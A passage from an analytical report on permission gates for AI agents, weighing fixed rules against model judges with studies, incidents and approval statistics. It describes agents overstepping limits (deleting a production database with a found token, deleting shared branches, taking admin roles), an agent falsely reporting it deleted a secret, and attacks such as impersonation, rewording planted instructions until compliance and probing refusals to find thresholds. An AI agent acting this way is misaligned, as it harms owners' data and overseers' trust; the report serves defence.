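The token works when the request differs from the approval, for example because another agent made it, but not when the request matches and the difference arises afterwards. Restricting the files and programs that a command can reach would probably fix those cases, because an unexpected script could then do little. In the shop's case, an approved 80-dollar refund might trigger a rule in the accounts software that also sends a 50-dollar voucher. The gate on the refund tool would never receive a request for the voucher, so the accounts software needs its own limit.

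Some of these counts depend on a strict reading of what an approval means. Wang treats a saved permission as valid only in the session that created it, but a user who chooses "always allow" may well want it to carry over to later sessions. The paper is also a working draft. Its tests covered one coding tool in environments built to expose the problem, so the rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary projects.

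### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most developers test a defence with benchmark attacks that were written before it existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack after seeing the result of each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

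That set included defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt, such as marking outside text and repeating the user's request. It also included models trained to resist known attacks, such as StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign. SecAlign's 1.9% attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore describes AgentDojo's attacks, and the shop shouldn't expect the same rate from someone who is trying to beat SecAlign. Training in particular calls for caution because, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), hand-written attacks cover too little for a model to learn to resist unfamiliar ones.

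*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacking model that tried to extract secrets from another model, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program in ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for rule gates, but the test covered secrets in text rather than actions, and a secret that the developer planted is much easier to recognise than a bad refund.

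The difference between a judge and a rule comes down to what the attacker can vary. Let *c* be the call for a 900-dollar refund, *t* the shop's own records and *x* the text the attacker writes. The two verdicts are

$$\text{rule: } R(c,t) \qquad\qquad \text{judge: } J(c,t,x)$$

Once the amount and account in *c* are fixed, no choice of *x* changes the rule's verdict. The judge's verdict can change with every rewording, and an attacker needs only one version that works, so Ray's guarantee for judges weakens under attack. Hiding the ticket from the judge, as AlignmentCheck does, still leaves the judge exposed to any free text in the call itself.

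A rule-based gate can still lack this protection. AgentTrust's patterns search the text of an action, which an attacker who controls the agent can reword. The shop should base its most important rules on fields that have no alternative wordings, such as the refund amount, or that it can check against its own order record, such as the account. It should let the judge only add refusals, as *Sapien* does.

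### What an attacker can still do within the rules

An attacker who can't break the refund rule can still abuse it, for instance by falsely claiming that a parcel never came. A courier's delivery record would give the gate another trusted field to check, though it wouldn't show whether a neighbour took the parcel.

An attacker may be able to find the gate's limits from its refusals, because a manipulated agent that learns which rule it broke also learns what to change. If it learns that refunds above 100 dollars need approval, it can request 99 dollars next. After several refusals on one ticket, the shop could give the agent a less specific reason and send the ticket to staff.

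With fixed limits, the shop can calculate the most it could lose, which it can't do from a judge's miss rate. Suppose it allows up to 500 dollars of refunds per card per day without review, and a group of attackers has made large purchases on 20 cards. They could take back 10,000 dollars in a day while keeping the goods. A daily limit of 3,000 dollars for the whole shop would reduce that to 3,000, however many cards they used and however well they wrote their tickets.

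Staff review larger claims, so the attacker is again trying to persuade a person. Someone who wants 900 dollars can send a forged receipt and a believable story, and the employee may approve the refund. SoundGate ensures that a rejection takes effect, but Khan says it can't improve the decision.

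## What deployed systems and incidents show

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six live agents. The researchers could attack in any way they liked, whereas benchmark designers decide beforehand what an attacker will try and what counts as harm. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, stored memory and messaging services. They had email accounts, files, a shell and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

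Shapira and colleagues ran the agents without a gate, put no limits on the agents' tools, and let them rewrite their own instructions. They also went against OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels. They wanted to find out which failures were possible, not how common they were. Their cases show what can go wrong without a gate, but any claim about what a gate would have changed is an inference.

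### Cases where a gate would have mattered

One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the person who owned an agent called Ash. In the channel they had been using, Ash noticed that the account's user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings and accepted new instructions about who had administrative access. A gate that compared the user ID with the owner's before any deletion would probably have refused in both channels. The gate would also have had to run where Ash couldn't access it through its shell.

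In another case, a researcher gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole mail setup. It asked for confirmation twice, but from the researcher instead of the owner. After the reset, the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand, and the email was still on the provider's server. A confirmation step would have helped only if the gate had sent the request to the owner.

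The agents also gave private email to people who had no right to it. Ash sent a researcher a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that were unrelated to that researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number but supplied the full email that contained it. A rule that only the owner may request the mailbox's contents would have stopped both disclosures, with no need to detect Social Security numbers. The rule would work best on the tool that reads email, because an agent can repeat what it has read in an ordinary chat reply.

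A researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit, then added instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it complied, much as in the adaptive attacks on model judges. After the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed several people from the Discord server. A rule requiring the owner's approval for every removal would have applied however the instructions were worded.

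### Cases where it would not

Some failures involved no action that a gate could have stopped. A researcher sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The attack required no action from the agent, though a storage limit would have helped. In another case, Kimi K2.5's provider cut off an agent's replies about Hong Kong politics, and the agent couldn't finish a legitimate task.

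A gate also wouldn't have corrected what the agents said about their own work. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, although the email still existed. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding to people, then replied to the next person who wrote.

Sometimes the model's own refusal was enough. Jarvis had access to the mail server's storage, and a researcher argued at length that it should edit an email there directly, but Jarvis refused every time. A gate would have had nothing to block in this case, though it would have added protection against a more persuasive attempt.

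### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder's account (Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*) and a reply from the hosting company Railway (Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) make it possible to reconstruct most of what happened.

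The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which nobody had asked it to do. According to Crane, the agent was instructed not to guess and never to run destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks changes to code, so the second rule didn't literally cover storage volumes, though its purpose was clear enough.

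Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession. It is useful for the rules it quotes, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to his question.

The agent deleted the volume using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that it wasn't obvious which kind to pick when creating one. Both can be partly right, since the tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where the holder can act but not whether the holder can delete things.

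Railway's API, the interface that programs use, lacked a safeguard that its website had. When a person deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours and let the customer undo the deletion. A deletion requested through the API took effect at once. This is a failure of complete mediation, because the safeguard didn't cover every route to the same action.

Several rules might have stopped the deletion, though this is an inference. The best is a delay on every volume deletion, however it is requested. Railway introduced this within days, so an API request now schedules a deletion that the customer can cancel. A token restricted to the staging environment would also have worked, provided the agent couldn't find a broader one.

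A rule in Cursor against shell commands containing "volumeDelete" would have caught this command, but the agent could have put the same request in a script. Human approval might also have failed, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. The agent wrongly assumed that deleting the volume would affect only staging, and a hurried developer could have made the same mistake unless the approval screen looked up the volume and labelled it "production".

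Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records. Railway later recovered the lost data from its own systems. This shows that it can matter a lot how much of a loss is recoverable, but PocketOS didn't know at the time that any of its lost data was.

### A request to clean up branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives brief examples adapted from the company's internal log of its agents' mistakes. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

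Anthropic doesn't say which credential the agent held, but it must have allowed deletion on the shared server for the command to do harm. The agent should have asked the user which branches to delete. Presumably, a gate could have paused any deletion on that server and shown the user the full list of branches. This would also interrupt users who wanted the shared branches deleted, but only once per clean-up.

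This case is harder for a gate than the PocketOS deletion, in which nobody at the company had asked for anything to be deleted. Here the user had asked for a deletion, so the gate would have to determine what the request covered.

### Controls in coding agents

Most coding agents already have some form of gate. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) checked 40 coding agents for ten kinds of control, such as blocking network access or limiting which files the agent can change. Of the 400 combinations of agent and control, it confirmed that the control was present in 205 and absent in 83. It couldn't settle the other 112, 69 of which were in closed-source products.

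Of the 205 controls, 109 are off until the user turns them on. This slightly overstates the problem because Zhu and colleagues count "auto-approve" as a control, although it removes confirmation requests and is safer left off. Without it, 83 of 175 controls are off by default, or just under half. Read-only mode is off by default in 30 of the 31 products that have it, presumably because most people want a coding agent to change code.

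Zhu and colleagues also tested six of the agents, all running the model GLM-5.2, on 23 coding tasks with misleading or malicious material placed where the agent would find it. This benchmark tested controls in products that people use. The table gives results for five of the controls as percentages of individual checks, such as whether a protected file changed. Each control had its own tasks, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

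| Control | Attack success, off → on | Change in legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 29.2% → 95.6% | +18.3 points |
| No network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | −34.0 points |
| List of permitted commands | Down 48.1 points | −1.5 points |
| List of forbidden commands | Down 40.4 points | +5.2 points |

In the first row, a second language model rather than a person answered the permission requests when auto-approve was off, so 29.2% describes that model's decisions. Forbidding certain commands increased the amount of legitimate work completed, partly because some tasks required a report without secret keys. Planted text told the agent to copy a key into the report, and the gate's refusal kept it out.

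### FIDES, OpenShell and what they leave to developers

FIDES, the labelling system that Costa and colleagues designed, is now available in Microsoft's Agent Framework. Microsoft calls it experimental, and it works only in Python. Developers have to turn it on and mark which tools return private data and which must not run after the agent has read untrusted text.

If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, FIDES treats it as untrusted and public. This protects against planted instructions but not against leaks, though Microsoft describes it as the safe choice. If the unlabeled tool reads customer records, for example, FIDES would treat those records as public, so a rule against posting private data on a public page wouldn't block them. A trial mode that logs violations without blocking anything lets developers measure false blocks before they turn on blocking, but it wouldn't reveal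 a leak caused by a missing label.

At the end of September 2026, Nvidia announced OpenShell, open-source software for running agents that restricts their access to systems and data. It came with Sentry, an authentication tool that monitors an agent's requests and responses. In IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?*, Ali Golshan of Nvidia says the aim is a "deterministic line" that an agent can't reason its way past. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, welcomes the work but expects companies to find it laborious to install. The article reports these opinions but no test results or adoption figures.

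A company has to add its own rules to each of these products. With FIDES, a developer must mark which of a shop's tools pay out money. Claude Code's automatic approval initially treats only the project the user is working in as trusted, so a company has to list its own servers and storage. A developer who builds an agent directly on a model provider's API has to supply the gate as well as the rules, since the model only returns tool calls.

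### How often people approve requests

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most requests were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would have approved them too, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

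Users' settings are better evidence that permission requests tire them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to measure how well people review permission requests. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a real database.

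If the shop's staff caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds instead of the 80% assumed earlier, the smallest refund worth reviewing would rise from 375 dollars to about 2,200. Staff who see a few held refunds a day should do better than testers on their fiftieth request, but the shop would have to measure this, which it could do by occasionally inserting a fake bad refund and recording whether anyone rejects it.

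### How often automatic approval is wrong

In Claude Code's alternative, auto mode, fixed rules allow file reads and changes within the project, and a model judge reviews most other actions. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so neither can directly influence its decisions. Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic said the mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

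Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the judge's, so people and the judge missed the same commands somewhat more often than expected by chance. Even 16 would have been a small addition, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands overall.

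Anthropic gave no false-block rate for that experiment, but it had measured one on an earlier version of the judge. The judge works in two stages, a quick check that blocks anything suspicious and a slower check that reconsiders those blocks. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of legitimate calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

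The second stage also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic tested the judge on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The judge missed 6.6% of them with the quick check alone and 17% with both stages. With so few cases, the true rate for the full system could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

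Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also looked for weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic changed the judge in response to some of these attacks, the judge's miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode did much worse in a test of 128 ambiguous requests to manage servers and software, missing 81% of the risky actions.

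| Who decided | Harmful actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11.0% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after changes | Apollo Research's artificial attacks | 7% |
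| Auto mode | Risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 81% partly reflects actions that the judge never reviewed. According to Machine Heart, many risky changes got through as edits to project files, which auto mode's fixed rules allow automatically. For example, an edit to a settings file might later change a live system. Improving the judge wouldn't fix this, because such edits never reach it. The ambiguous scenarios are also weak evidence of how often auto mode fails on ordinary requests.

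Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. The models resisted almost every attack on their own, so there were few left for the gate to block.

In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex followed the attacker's instructions in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. If nothing else differed between the two modes, the review prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks designed for Codex's reviewer might succeed more often. OpenAI has updated the reviewer since the test.

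In the closest thing to a field comparison, a model rated the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The safety system could also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower the share with serious harm even if the gate had prevented nothing.

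### Why incident reports can't give a success rate

A gate's success rate is the share of harmful requests that it blocks. If *B* is the number it blocks and *H* is the number that go through, the rate is

$$\frac{B}{B + H}$$

Incident reports contain some of *H* and almost none of *B*. The public AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469. The database would have no such entry if a gate had held the request and Crane had rejected it. A company has little reason to publicise a loss it avoided, especially if doing so would reveal what its agents can access.

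Suppose one company's agents make 1,000 harmful requests and its gate blocks 990. Another company has no gate, and its agents make 10 harmful requests. Both companies have 10 incidents to report, even though the first company's gate blocks 99% of harmful requests.

Unusually, Anthropic has published accounts of three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing records chose a role with full administrative control. These examples show that the gate can stop serious mistakes, but Anthropic selected them, and they don't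 show how many other mistakes the gate missed.

The total number of blocks wouldn't show how well a gate works, even if it were published. Anthropic's auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the gate is useful, but a block may have prevented a disaster or merely delayed an ordinary command. Somebody would have to check a random sample of the blocked actions to find out, and a sample of the allowed ones to estimate what the gate missed.

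Even Anthropic's 52 real cases leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee had rejected an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.
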